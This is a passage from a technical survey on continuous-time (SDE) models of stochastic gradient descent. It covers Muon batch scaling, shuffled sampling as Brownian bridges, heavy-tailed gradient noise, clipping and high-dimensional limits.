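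The SDE for Muon linearises the step that replaces UΛVᵀ with UVᵀ. Xie (2026), in *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima*, calculates how much randomness a linear description can leave out when noise dominates. In that regime the average update is proportional to the gradient, as in SGD, but for large square matrices the variance of one update is 39 percent higher than that of a linear method with the same average update. Momentum reduces the excess over many steps, to 8 percent for 64 × 64 matrices with a momentum coefficient of 0.95. These figures assume Gaussian noise of equal strength in every entry. *Phases of Muon* (2026) predicts Muon's loss over a whole run from the batch size, matrix dimension and learning rate.

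Dang and colleagues compared their rule with hundreds of alternatives in language-model training and image classification. The language-model training used 1.7 billion tokens, in batches of 128,000 to 2 million, and the image classification used CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10. The table lists the main rules for a batch κ times larger.

| Rule | Learning rate | 1 minus momentum coefficient | Weight decay |
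|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, from the SDE | × κ | none | not specified |
| AdamW, Mlodozeniec and colleagues | × √κ | × κ | × √κ |
| AdamW, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues | × √κ | × √κ | × √κ |
| Muon, from the SDE | × κ | × κ | unchanged |
| Muon, from a convergence bound | × √κ | unchanged | unchanged |
| Muon, best overall on language | unchanged | unchanged | × κ |
| Muon, best overall on images | × √κ | unchanged | unchanged |

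The SDE rule was not the best in either setting. On language, both theoretical rules did worse than changing nothing once the batch reached 1 million tokens. On images, the rule from the convergence bound stayed within 0.006 nats of the loss after full retuning. The best rule also changed within the language experiment, from square-root scaling of the learning rates at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens to fixed learning rates at 1 and 2 million.

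This tests the scaling rule directly and the SDE only indirectly. The derivation treats one coefficient of Muon as fixed, but the implementation changes it together with the momentum, so the rule would not preserve the SDE exactly even in the limit of small steps. The results still count against using the rule as a default for large batches.

Dang and colleagues trace the failure to differences between directions in parameter space. In a quadratic model, they tune the learning rate of SignSGD with momentum in a single direction. The best learning rate grows roughly as √B when the curvature is low relative to the noise, and closer to linearly in B when it is high. A network has directions of both kinds, so no single exponent fits all of them.

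They tested this explanation during language-model training by raising the batch size from 128,000 to 2 million tokens with square-root scaling. In some runs they kept the small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions. When the switch came between steps 1,000 and 9,000, this removed between 35 and 59.5 percent of the resulting loss gap over the next 134 million tokens. Keeping the small-batch updates in 768 random directions instead changed the gap by at most 3 percent. When the switch came near the end of training, with the learning rate already falling, keeping them in the sharpest directions made no significant difference.

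## Sampling without replacement

The limit theorems so far assume that the noise is a martingale difference, which holds when every step draws fresh examples. Training on a finite data set rarely works this way. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), deep learning uses sampling without replacement much more often. In each pass, called an epoch, the program uses every example once, in some order.

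*Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, 2026) describes three common ways to choose the order of the samples. Random reshuffling draws a new random order for every epoch, single shuffling draws one random order and keeps it, and the incremental gradient method uses a fixed, non-random order.

### Four examples at fixed parameters

Suppose a data set has four examples whose gradients, at fixed parameters, differ from their average by 3, 1, −1 and −3. With replacement, each step has an independent error of variance 5. Without replacement, the four errors sum to zero in every epoch, whatever their order, so the first three determine the last. If the first error is 3, for example, the other three sum to −3, so the second has mean −1 instead of zero.

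| Steps | Variance of the summed noise, with replacement | Without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 8 | 40 | 0 |

Two errors from the same epoch of n steps have covariance −Σ/(n − 1), and the sum of the first k errors has covariance kΣ(n − k)/(n − 1). The same formulas hold for batches if they divide the data set evenly.

*Computing the Variance of Shuffling Stochastic Gradient Algorithms via Power Spectral Density* (2022) calculates the correlations under random reshuffling when observation starts at a random point in an epoch. With four training examples, the correlations between errors one, two and three steps apart are −1/4, −1/6 and −1/12. Counted over both earlier and later steps, they add up to −1, which exactly cancels the error's own variance, normalized to 1. The accumulated variance therefore has zero long-run growth, whereas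 positive correlations multiplied it by nine in the earlier example of data with memory.

If the data set stays fixed while η tends to zero, the cumulative noise M_η at fixed parameters converges to zero rather than to Brownian motion. In the example, the summed noise never exceeds 4 in size, so |M_η| is at most 4√η, or 0.4 when η = 0.01. With replacement, the standard deviation of M_η after one unit of training time is 2.24. This cancellation is why, as *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (2026) puts it informally, one reshuffled epoch makes about the same progress as one noiseless gradient step n times as long.

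### The Brownian bridge

The limit is random if the epoch gets longer as the steps get smaller. After a fraction s of the epoch, the summed noise divided by √n has a variance that tends to s(1 − s)Σ as n grows. This variance peaks at Σ/4 halfway through the epoch and returns to zero at the end. It is the variance of a Brownian bridge, the process that random scaling uses to build confidence intervals.

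Donsker's theorem shows that the whole path converges. Suppose the gradients of the n examples at the fixed parameters are independent draws Z_1, …, Z_n with variance σ². The error at step k is Z_k minus the average of all n draws, so the running sum of the errors is the running sum of the Z_k minus the straight line that joins its two ends. As in random scaling, the limit is therefore the bridge σ(W(s) − sW(1)). Shuffling independent draws does not change their joint law, so any order chosen without looking at the data gives the same limit for one epoch.

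The standard bridge B also solves the equation

dB = −B/(1 − s) ds + dW.

The drift of the Brownian bridge is the continuous version of the effect in the four-example data set, where earlier errors help predict the next one. If the first k of n errors sum to S, the remaining n − k sum to −S, so the next error has mean −S/(n − k).

### Flat directions have the least noise

In a real run, the gradient pulls the parameters back towards the minimum, so the effect of old errors decays. In a direction of curvature a, this takes about 1/(ηa) steps. If an epoch is much longer than that, an early displacement decays before later errors can cancel it, so sampling without replacement changes little.

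A quadratic loss with curvature a makes this exact when the examples' gradients differ only by constants. For small ηa and random reshuffling, the variance of the parameter at the end of an epoch, after many epochs, is the value for sampling with replacement multiplied by

1 − (2/θ) tanh(θ/2), where θ = ηan.

The table gives this ratio for η = 0.01 and 400 steps per epoch.

| Curvature a | θ | Variance relative to sampling with replacement |
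|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00013 |

The standard SDE is therefore nearly right in sharp directions but badly wrong in flat ones, which *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) studies. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the variance in nearly flat directions grows in proportion to the number of steps. Its derivation assumes independent batches, and the paper notes that sampling without replacement correlates the updates and complicates the analysis. In a completely flat direction where each example's gradient stays constant, however, a reshuffled run would return to its starting point after every epoch.

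The product ηnH of learning rate, epoch length and curvature also appears in bounds on the loss. Suppose that every example's loss is convex with curvature at most H, and let σ*² be the noise variance at the minimum. With replacement, the known bound on the excess loss of the averaged iterates has a noise term of order ησ*². Liu proves that random reshuffling multiplies this term by the smaller of 1 and ηnH at any learning rate up to about 1/H, so its guarantee is never worse in order than the one for independent sampling. Earlier bounds for reshuffling required a learning rate below about 1/(nH), which is far smaller than the values used in practice.

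### Repeating the data set

The errors above are measured from the data set's average gradient, while the earlier sections mostly measure them from the gradient of the population loss, the expected loss on new data. These two gradients differ because the data set is a random sample. At fixed parameters the difference is the same at every step, so its sum grows linearly with the number of steps. If the population gradient in the four-example case is 1 below the data set's average, the errors become 4, 2, 0 and −2, and their running sum rises by 4 over each epoch.

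Perko (2025), in *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement*, combines both parts in one random path. Let τ = nη be the training time of one epoch, and number the epochs from zero. During epoch j, the path is

Ŵ(t) = √τ B_j(t/τ − j) + (t/√τ) V.

Each B_j is a standard Brownian bridge, and V is a standard normal variable independent of all the bridges. The bridges describe the order of the examples within each epoch, and V describes the sampling error of the data set. Perko calls this path an epoched Brownian motion.

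During the first epoch every example is new, and Ŵ is an ordinary Brownian motion. The bridge contributes variance t(1 − t/τ) and the linear term t²/τ, which add up to t. Each later epoch repeats the sampling error of the first instead of adding an independent one, so after ten epochs Ŵ has standard deviation 10√τ, compared with 3.2√τ for Brownian motion.

The shuffling scheme determines how the bridges are related.

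| Scheme | Order of the examples | Bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Single shuffle | The same in every epoch | All identical |
| Random reshuffling | New in every epoch | Independent |
| Flip-flop single shuffle | The same, but reversed in every second epoch | Each is the previous one run backwards with its sign changed |
| Flip-flop random reshuffling | New in every second epoch, reversed in the epoch after it | Independent pairs, related within each pair as in the row above |

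The sign changes because the errors sum to zero. If the errors come in the order 3, 1, −3, −1, their running sums are 3, 4, 1, 0. In reverse order, the running sums are −1, −4, −3, 0.

Flip-flop orders also cancel most of the noise left by a single epoch. On the quadratic loss above, each running sum displaces the parameter for one step, which changes the gradient. Over an epoch, these changes shift the parameter by about η²a times the sum of the running sums. This sum is 8 in the first epoch and −8 in the reversed one, so the two shifts cancel to leading order.

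### Why the model uses Young integrals

Perko puts the new path into the standard SDE in place of Brownian motion:

dY = −u(t)∇L(Y) dt + u(t)√η σ dŴ,

where L is the population loss, u(t) is a learning-rate schedule that multiplies η, and σ is a constant matrix.

Itô integration requires the driving path to be a semimartingale, the sum of a local martingale (a slight generalisation of a martingale) and a path of finite total variation. The single-shuffle path is not a semimartingale. After the first epoch, an observer knows the rest of the path exactly. A martingale cannot move when its future is already known, so all later movement would have to come from the part with finite variation. But the path repeats a Brownian path, whose total variation is infinite. For the same reason, neither flip-flop order gives a semimartingale, because the observer can predict every reversed epoch. Random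 reshuffling does give one, because its bridges are new in each epoch and the bridge equation above splits each into a Brownian motion and a drift of finite variation.

Perko treats all four schemes with the Young integral, which needs no probability theory. For a given path, the integral is the limit of the sums of u(r)(Ŵ(s) − Ŵ(r)) over the subintervals [r, s] of ever finer partitions of the time interval. The limit exists if the Hölder exponents of the integrand u and the driver Ŵ add up to more than 1. A path has Hölder exponent α if it moves by at most a constant times δ^α within a time δ. Brownian paths and bridges have every exponent below ½, and a Lipschitz schedule u has exponent 1, so the condition holds.

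It would fail if the noise coefficient depended on Y, because such a coefficient is generally as rough as the driver and the exponents would then add up to slightly less than 1. The two integrals in the coin-flip example differed by t/2 in this same borderline case. The model therefore needs a constant noise coefficient, so it cannot describe noise that vanishes as training approaches a perfect fit.

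### Shuffled random walks converge to the driver

In *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*, Perko proves that epoched bridges are limits of discrete sums (Theorem 7.6.1). The sums use independent random numbers Z_1, …, Z_n with a common distribution, mean zero, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment. Each epoch adds up all n numbers in an order that may be random but does not depend on their values. An index chosen at random from 1 to n has a relative position in each epoch, from 0 for first to 1 for last. As n grows, the joint distribution of these positions must converge to a fixed, non-random distribution, called a permuton.

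Under these conditions, the running sum divided by √n, minus the straight line through its values at the ends of the epochs, converges weakly as a path to a chain of Brownian bridges. The covariance between the bridges of two different epochs i and j is

Cov(B_i(r), B_j(s)) = F_ij(r, s) − rs,

where F_ij(r, s) is the limiting share of examples that appear both in the first fraction r of epoch i and in the first fraction s of epoch j. This formula holds because two sums of independent terms covary only through the terms they share. Halfway through both epochs, the share is ½ if the order is the same, ¼ if the orders are independent and 0 if one order reverses the other. The covariances are therefore ¼, 0 and −¼.

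The proof shows tightness separately for each epoch, as in Donsker's theorem, and uses a central limit theorem for dependent terms to find the joint limit at finitely many times. Perko then uses the continuous mapping theorem to subtract the line and join the epochs. The limit is Gaussian only if the permuton is non-random. If a coin flip before training determined whether to repeat or reverse the first epoch's order, the limit would be a mixture of two Gaussian processes.

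### Convergence to the minimum for the data set

Perko also proves that the equation has a unique solution and studies where it goes. For this result the loss is strongly convex with a Lipschitz gradient and a Hölder continuous Hessian, and the schedule is u(t) = (1 + ct)^{−β} with β between 0 and 1. With the factor √η absorbed into σ, the solution converges with probability one to the point where

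∇L(y) = σŴ(τ)/τ.

The right-hand side is the slope of the linear part of the noise. Since this part pushes in the same direction throughout training, it shifts the minimum instead of averaging out. The bridges return to zero after every epoch, so their effect fades with the learning rate. The distance from the limit at time t is at most of order

t^{−β} √(log t).

The logarithm comes from the largest of the many bridges up to time t. It disappears if the run has only finitely many different bridges, as with a single shuffle. With fresh samples, fluctuations around the minimum are of the order of the square root of the learning rate, which is t^{−β/2}. For β = ½, a hundredfold increase in t reduces them about threefold, compared with nearly tenfold for the epoched equation.

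In linear regression, the random limit is normal with mean equal to the true coefficients and covariance s²κ^{−1}/n, where s² is the variance of the label noise and κ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Perko identifies these as the mean and covariance of the least-squares estimator, which minimises the loss on the data set. The covariances match for large n. With one Gaussian input and 100 examples, the exact variance of the estimator is s²/(98κ), about 2 percent higher than s²/(100κ). The limit also does not equal the estimator itself, because Perko draws Ŵ independently of the data. Still, the equation correctly predicts that repeated passes lead to the minimum for the data set, which is typically at a distance of order 1/√n from the population minimum. An SDE driven by Brownian motion does not capture this error because it models every epoch as if it used new data.

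Gürbüzbalaban, Ozdaglar and Parrilo had already proved a rate of t^{−β}, with β between ½ and 1, for the actual single-shuffle algorithm on sums of quadratic losses. Their constant can grow as the square of the number of examples, n, whereas Perko's theorem suggests a factor of n^{½−β}, which shrinks with n when β is above ½. Perko's proof also covers smaller β because it avoids martingale arguments, which require the squared step sizes to have a finite sum.

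### The missing link to the algorithm

These comparisons are only suggestive, because no theorem bounds the distance between the equation and SGD without replacement. The scaling limit applies only to sums of fixed numbers, and the convergence theorem only to the equation. Perko calls the approximation heuristic and leaves a rigorous theory for later work.

Earlier results are enough to derive a limit for the parameters in one special case, where the loss is quadratic and the examples' gradients differ only by constants. The noise then does not depend on the parameters, and the parameter path is a continuous function of the noise path, whether or not the noise is Brownian. So at a constant learning rate, the scaling limit for the noise gives a limit for the parameters as n grows and η shrinks with nη fixed.

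For other losses, each example's error changes as the parameters move. In the one-weight model with perfect labels, an example with input u has error (u² − 1)(w − m). Over an epoch of training time 1, the gap w − m shrinks by a factor of about 2.7, so examples late in the epoch cannot cancel the errors of early ones, and the noise no longer sums to zero. A proof for general losses would have to control this remainder, which depends on the order of the examples because that order affects the parameters. Perko's regression example also assumes far more examples than parameters, while large neural networks often have more parameters than examples.

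## Gradient noise with infinite variance

The limit theorems above require gradient errors with finite variance. If the variance is infinite, the few largest errors contribute as much to the accumulated noise as all the others together, and the rescaled noise converges to a process with jumps instead of Brownian motion. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether the gradient noise of neural networks behaves this way.

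### Why single errors survive the rescaling

An error ξ has a regularly varying tail with index α if

P(|ξ| > x) = x^{−α} b(x),

where b varies slowly, meaning that b(cx)/b(x) tends to 1 as x grows, for every fixed c > 0. Constants and logarithms vary slowly. When α is between 1 and 2, the error has a finite mean but an infinite variance.

Sums of n independent errors of this kind, with mean zero, grow like n^{1/α} instead of √n. For α = 1.5 and n = 10,000, n^{1/α} is about 464, while √n is 100. Suppose that P(|ξ| > x) is exactly x^{−1.5} for x ≥ 1, and that both signs are equally likely. The largest of 10,000 errors in absolute value exceeds 464y with probability about 1 − exp(−y^{−1.5}), so its median is about 590, which is comparable to the size of the sum. If the errors were standard normal, the largest would typically be about 4, or 4 percent of the sum's standard deviation.

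Dividing the sum by n^{1/α} therefore does not make the largest terms negligible. In the example, the number of errors above 464y is roughly Poisson with mean y^{−1.5}. If 10,000 steps make up one unit of time, the rescaled path jumps by more than 1 about once per unit of time and by more than 0.1 about 32 times. The jump condition of the martingale theorem fails, and the limit path is discontinuous.

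The limit at a fixed time is a stable law, which means that the sum of n independent copies has the same distribution as one copy multiplied by n^{1/α}, apart from a possible shift. The symmetric stable law with scale σ has characteristic function exp(−|σz|^α), and when α = 2 it is the normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2σ². The whole path converges to a stable Lévy process, whose increments are independent and stable, with a scale proportional to t^{1/α} over a time t. This convergence holds for the path that jumps from one value to the next. It fails if we join the values by straight lines, because the limit has jumps and continuous paths can converge in the Skorokhod metric only to a continuous path.

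### Limit theorems for SGD

In SGD, the noise added to the parameters by time t is of order η × (t/η)^{1/α}, or η^{1−1/α} for fixed t. When α > 1, this tends to zero as η → 0, so the parameters still converge to gradient flow, but more slowly. For α = 1.5, reducing the deviation tenfold requires a learning rate 1,000 times smaller, compared with 100 times smaller for finite variance.

Blanchet and colleagues prove that the deviation from gradient flow, multiplied by η^{1/α−1} and a slowly varying factor, converges in the Skorokhod topology to the solution of

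dU = −∇²L(x̄(t)) U dt + dJ.

This is the equation from the finite-variance case with a jump process J in place of the Brownian term. J has independent increments and no Brownian part. Besides fresh samples, the theorem assumes the following:

- The gradient estimates have regularly varying tails with the same α between 1 and 2 at all parameter values, and the directions of the largest ones have a limiting distribution.
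- The gradient of each example's loss is Lipschitz, with one constant for all examples.
- The Hessian is continuous along the gradient flow, and the error of the linear approximation to ∇L over a distance r is at most a constant times r^q, for some q between 2 − 1/α and α. A bounded, Lipschitz Hessian is enough for this.

Blanchet and colleagues allow the law of the jumps to change along the gradient flow, but their Lipschitz assumption keeps it the same throughout training. Under this assumption, moving the parameters a fixed distance can change each example's gradient only by a bounded amount, and a bounded change does not affect a regularly varying tail.

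One of their examples, a logistic regression with a single weight, a true weight of 1 and heavy-tailed inputs, lies outside this assumption. While the current weight is negative, the model misclassifies large inputs, and their gradients are about as large as the inputs. Once the weight is positive, the model classifies them correctly with near certainty, and large gradients become extremely rare. In simulations where the weight started at −1, the rescaled deviation jumped until the weight crossed zero and then fluctuated like a Brownian path. Heavy-tailed data therefore need not produce heavy-tailed gradient noise at the minimum.

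For decreasing steps η_k = ck^{−ρ} with ρ between 0 and 1, the error of the last iterate is of order η_k^{1−1/α}, up to the slowly varying factor. The rescaled error converges to the stationary distribution of the equation above with the Hessian fixed at its value at the minimum. This result requires a condition stronger than strong convexity. With steps c/k, c must exceed (1 − 1/α)/λ, where λ is the smallest curvature. The error then shrinks like k^{−(1−1/α)}, which is k^{−1/3} for α = 1.5.

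The closest earlier theorem, from 1969, covered only a single parameter, noise that did not depend on that parameter, and tails without a varying factor b. Removing these restrictions is difficult because the noise may not have a finite α-th moment, so Markov's inequality does not give the right rate. Blanchet and colleagues first treat symmetric noise, then split asymmetric noise into two parts that they can symmetrise separately.

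The continuous-time limit can be checked exactly for a quadratic loss with curvature 1 and symmetric α-stable gradient noise of scale 1. For α = 1.5 and a constant step size η = 0.01, the stationary distribution of the parameter is stable with scale 0.1647, and the limit predicts 0.1644. At η = 0.5, the exact scale is 0.669 and the limit predicts 0.606.

Averaging the iterates does not restore the Gaussian limit. *Convergence Rates of Stochastic Gradient Descent under Infinite Noise Variance* (2021) proves that, for a class of strongly convex losses, the rescaled averages converge to a multivariate stable law. With α = 1.5, the error of the average after a million steps is of order 0.01, compared with 0.001 for finite variance. *Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), which treats the iterates as a nonlinear time series, also obtains a stable limit for averages in special cases, but says the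 limit for general nonlinear SGD is unknown.

### The dispute over neural networks

*A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban, 2019) proposed stable noise as a model of gradient noise in deep learning, in order to study how SGD leaves a basin of the loss. A Brownian path has to climb over the barrier, while a Lévy process can jump across it, so for the Lévy process the width of the basin matters more than its depth.

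To measure α, they split the training set into disjoint batches at fixed parameters and subtracted the full gradient from each batch gradient. They then joined all the coordinates of all the errors into one long list and added up the list in groups of K numbers. If the numbers are independent draws from one symmetric stable law, the sums are K^{1/α} times as large as single terms, which gives the estimator

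1/α ≈ (mean of log|sum| − mean of log|term|) / log K.

On CIFAR-10 images, the estimates were 1.1 to 1.2 for fully connected networks and 1.0 to 1.1 for sufficiently wide convolutional ones. They did not rise with batch size, although they should have if larger batches made the noise more Gaussian.

*A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020), by Zeke Xie, Issei Sato and Masashi Sugiyama, objected that this method treats the noise in every parameter as identically distributed. That assumption can cause large errors even when all the noise is Gaussian and independent. For example, if half the parameters have noise variance 1 and the other half one millionth, and each group of 1,000 contains equal numbers of both kinds, the estimator gives α ≈ 1.05 instead of 2.

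Li and colleagues proved that correlations cause the same problem. For groups of d Gaussian errors with equal variances and a correlation of β between every pair, the expected estimate of 1/α is

½ log(βd² + (1 − β)d) / log d.

With d = 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 gives α ≈ 1.5 and a correlation of 0.1 gives α ≈ 1.2. Real gradient errors have correlations of both signs, which partly cancel in a sum, so the formula does not explain the published values by itself. But it removes the main support for them. In both examples the estimate depends only on ratios between variances and covariances. A larger batch divides every variance and covariance by the same factor, so the estimate would not rise with batch size even if the noise were exactly Gaussian.

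Li and colleagues also found that the estimated total variance of the noise in image networks did not keep growing with the number of samples n. With α = 1.5, the estimate would grow like n^{1/3}, or tenfold for a thousandfold increase in samples. In their matched-covariance experiments, the shape of the noise had no apparent effect on accuracy.

In *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) ran formal tests that separate variation between parameters from variation between batches. They held the 62,006 parameters of LeNet, a small image network, at their random initial values and computed gradients for 5,000 batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images.

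| Values tested together | Consistent with a power law | Consistent with a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters, one batch | 81.8% of batches | 0.3% of batches |
| One parameter, all batches | 0% of parameters | 66.8% of parameters |

Only the second row concerns gradient noise, since it shows how one parameter's gradient varies with the batch. The first row mostly reflects differences in scale between parameters. A test at the 5 percent level should accept about 95 percent of parameters whose noise is Gaussian, so for many parameters the noise was neither Gaussian nor a power law. The share accepted as Gaussian rose with the batch size but stayed well below 95 percent even for batches of 1,000.

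In *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Battash, Wolf and Lindenbaum (2024) also examined each parameter separately and reached the opposite conclusion. They fitted a Gaussian and a symmetric stable law to the noise of about 10,000 parameters per network. For a vision transformer with batches of 32, the average fitting error was 0.065 for the Gaussian and 0.007 for the stable law, which fitted better for 99.7 percent of the parameters. The stable law also fitted better for about 97 percent of the parameters in CLIP, a model of images and text, and for 88 to 97 percent in image generators. The fitted α varied widely between parameters, and in several networks the layers near the output had heavier tails. Battash and colleagues therefore model SGD with a separate Lévy process, and a separate α, for each parameter.

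This comparison avoids the pooling problem but favours the stable law. The Gaussian is the special case α = 2, so the stable family has an extra parameter and can almost always fit at least as well. Noise with a sharp peak and occasional large values would also look closer to a stable law than to a Gaussian, even if its variance were finite. When the batch size doubled from 32 to 64, the Gaussian error fell for all six ImageNet models, as expected with finite variance, but for CLIP it was no lower at a batch size of 256 than at 32. The results are good evidence against Gaussian noise at these batch sizes, but weak evidence for infinite variance.

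### Measurements on language models

The evidence for heavy-tailed gradient noise is stronger in language models. In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) presented evidence that this noise is one reason SGD performs badly on language models. According to Li and colleagues, the same group found that the variance estimate for BERT, an early language model, had not settled after 10 million samples, while the noise of an image network had finite variance. Li and colleagues left open how well the SDE describes training in cases like BERT's.

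Recent measurements also suggest infinite variance. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) reports gradient noise consistent with a tail index of about 1.5 in a 70-million-parameter model trained from scratch on 1.4 billion tokens.

*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) applies the 2019 estimator to a small GPT model and also compares the noise in individual, randomly chosen parameters with a Gaussian. The tails of this noise are also heavier than Gaussian, which pooling cannot explain. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids pooling by measuring only the length of the whole gradient error in each batch. It compares the distribution of these lengths with a model whose second moment is infinite. One of its data sets provides 1,239 batches of four examples, and the other provides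 420. Samples of this size can show that large errors are common, but they cannot distinguish an infinite variance from a very large one.

### Heavy-tailed parameters from light-tailed noise

The parameters can have heavy tails even if the gradient noise at every fixed parameter value has finite moments of all orders. In the one-weight model of the earlier sections, with a normal input u and normal label noise ε, the gap D between the weight and its target follows

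D_{k+1} = (1 − ηu²)D_k + ηuε.

The factor 1 − ηu² usually shrinks the gap, but an input with u² > 2/η enlarges it. A run of such inputs enlarges the gap repeatedly, which produces a power-law tail in the stationary distribution. The tail index is the positive α that solves E|1 − ηu²|^α = 1. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) gives α ≈ 2.90 for η = ½, so the weight has a finite variance but no finite third moment. The variance becomes infinite at η = ⅔, where the mean of (1 − ηu²)² reaches 1. At η = 0.01 the index is well above 100, and the tail has no practical importance.

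*The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) also identifies the random multiplier as the main source of heavy tails in linear regression, and argues that SDEs driven by stable Lévy processes are more adequate when α is below 2. But a power law in the parameters does not require a Lévy process. The standard Brownian SDE for the one-weight model,

dD = −D dt + √(η(2D² + s²)) dW,

where s² is the variance of ε, has a stationary density proportional to (2D² + s²)^{−1−1/(2η)}. Its tail index is 1 + 1/η, which is 3 at η = ½, close to the exact 2.90. The heavy tail comes from noise that grows with the distance from the target. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model misses it because its noise is constant.

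A power law is also hard to recognise from the iterates. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* simulated 10 million steps of this example, and a likelihood-ratio test still could not reject a log-normal distribution.

### Large but finite variance

With a finite data set and fixed parameters, the gradient error can take only finitely many values, so its variance is finite. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* extends this conclusion to data distributions with finite fourth moments by tracking the variance through the forward and backward passes of a network with Lipschitz activation functions. It attributes the apparent heavy tails to batches that are too small. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the distance between the distribution of the standardised error for a batch of size b and a normal distribution is at most a constant times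 √(kurtosis/b), so the batch size that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to the kurtosis.

If the variance is finite, the limit as η tends to zero is Brownian, but this limit may describe an actual run poorly. Suppose that errors have the tail x^{−1.5} from the first example, but are capped at 100 million in size, keeping their sign. The variance is then about 40,000, so the sum of 10,000 errors has a standard deviation of 20,000. Yet the sum stays below 4,000 in size in about 95 percent of runs, compared with 16 percent for a normal variable with the same variance, because the rare errors that account for most of the variance almost never occur in a run of this length. An error reaches the cap about once every 10¹² steps on average, and the Brownian limit becomes accurate only after far more steps than that. For shorter runs the stable limit is the better approximation, even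 though its variance is infinite and the true variance is finite.

### What gradient clipping changes

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient estimate longer than a threshold c to length c and leaves the others unchanged. Even if the noise at fixed parameters has infinite variance, clipping at a fixed c makes every moment finite. The clipped errors, centered at their mean, then satisfy the conditions of the martingale theorem and have a Gaussian limit. However, the mean of the clipped gradient generally differs from ∇L. As η tends to zero, the parameters follow the flow of this mean, which may converge to a point other than the minimum.

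Raising the clipping threshold reduces the bias but increases the variance. Suppose the large errors are all positive, with tail x^{−1.5}. Clipping them at c creates a bias of about 2/√c and leaves a variance of about 4√c. Over one unit of training time, the bias moves the parameter by 2/√c, and the noise has a standard deviation of √(4η√c). These two quantities are equal when c = η^{−2/3}. At η = 0.0001, this threshold is 464 and clipping affects one error in 10,000. Both quantities are then 0.093. They are of order η^{1/3}, like the typical deviation without clipping, so the main benefit of clipping is that it removes extreme deviations. If the noise is symmetric, the bias vanishes at the minimum and a lower threshold is safe. *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (2025) analyses the trade-off for noise that ranges from finite variance to infinite mean.

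In a synthetic regression in *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025), plain averaged SGD performed best without added noise, but clipping and adaptive updates performed much better under heavy-tailed noise. Muon limits the effect of large gradients by fixing the length of every update. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) shows that Muon works without clipping even when the noise has only a finite p-th moment, for p between 1 and 2. The number of gradient evaluations needed to reach gradient size ε grows like ε^{−4} for p = 2 and ε^{−5} for p = 1.5.

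Clipping also removes heavy tails caused by random multipliers. In the one-weight model, a clipped update moves the weight by at most ηc, so a large input no longer multiplies the gap. Far from the target, almost every update moves the weight towards the target by nearly ηc. At any learning rate, the stationary distribution therefore has exponential tails instead of power-law tails.

If the variance is large but finite, the Brownian limit holds as η tends to zero, and clipping changes how small η must be for the limit to be accurate. A threshold above the largest error has no effect. A lower threshold shrinks the rare large errors that delay convergence to a Gaussian, but it introduces the same bias as before if those errors mostly point in one direction.

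## Models whose dimension grows

The theorems so far keep the number of parameters, d, fixed while the learning rate η tends to zero. In a large model, the noise in each parameter may be tiny, but the combined effect across all parameters is not. To capture this, theorists let d grow as η shrinks, usually with η = c/d for a constant c. A run of training time t then takes td/c steps. With one fresh example per step, the amount of data grows in proportion to d.

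### Why the whole path has no limit

Suppose the loss is flat, the run starts at the origin, and the gradient noise is standard normal and independent across coordinates. At time t, each coordinate has variance ηt, and the squared length of x has mean ηtd. For fixed d, this mean tends to zero with η, consistent with gradient flow, which stays at the origin. If η = c/d, the mean is ct in every dimension. With d = 1,000 and η = 0.001, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.032 at t = 1, while the squared length has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.045.

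The parameter paths for different d lie in different spaces, so they cannot converge without a common space. Adding zeros to the end of each vector puts them all in one infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, but the paths are not tight there. Every coordinate tends to zero, so the only possible limit is the zero path, but the squared norm at time t tends to ct.

The squared length does converge to the non-random function ct. Theorists therefore track a fixed number of summary statistics, which are functions of the parameters. Typical choices are the length of a weight vector, its correlation with a true signal, and the loss. These can become deterministic while the parameters stay random. In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), for example, the Brownian term remains in the equation for the full path, but its effect on the statistics vanishes as the dimension grows.

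### The limit theorem for summary statistics

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, give conditions under which a vector u = (u_1, …, u_k) of summary statistics has a limit. They assume a fresh example at every step. Their first condition, localisability, controls the size of the noise and the smoothness of the statistics. It must hold uniformly over all parameters at which the statistics stay in a bounded region:

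- The second derivatives of each u_i are at most of order 1/√η, and the third derivatives are bounded.
- The true gradient is bounded, and the eighth moment of the length of the noise ξ is at most of order 1/η⁴. With η = c/d, this allows noise of order one in every coordinate.
- The fourth moment of ∇u_i·ξ is at most of order 1/η², and the variance of ξᵀ∇²u_i ξ is much smaller than 1/η³.

The second condition, asymptotic closability, requires the statistics to determine their own evolution. As d grows, two expressions that depend on all the parameters must approach functions of u alone:

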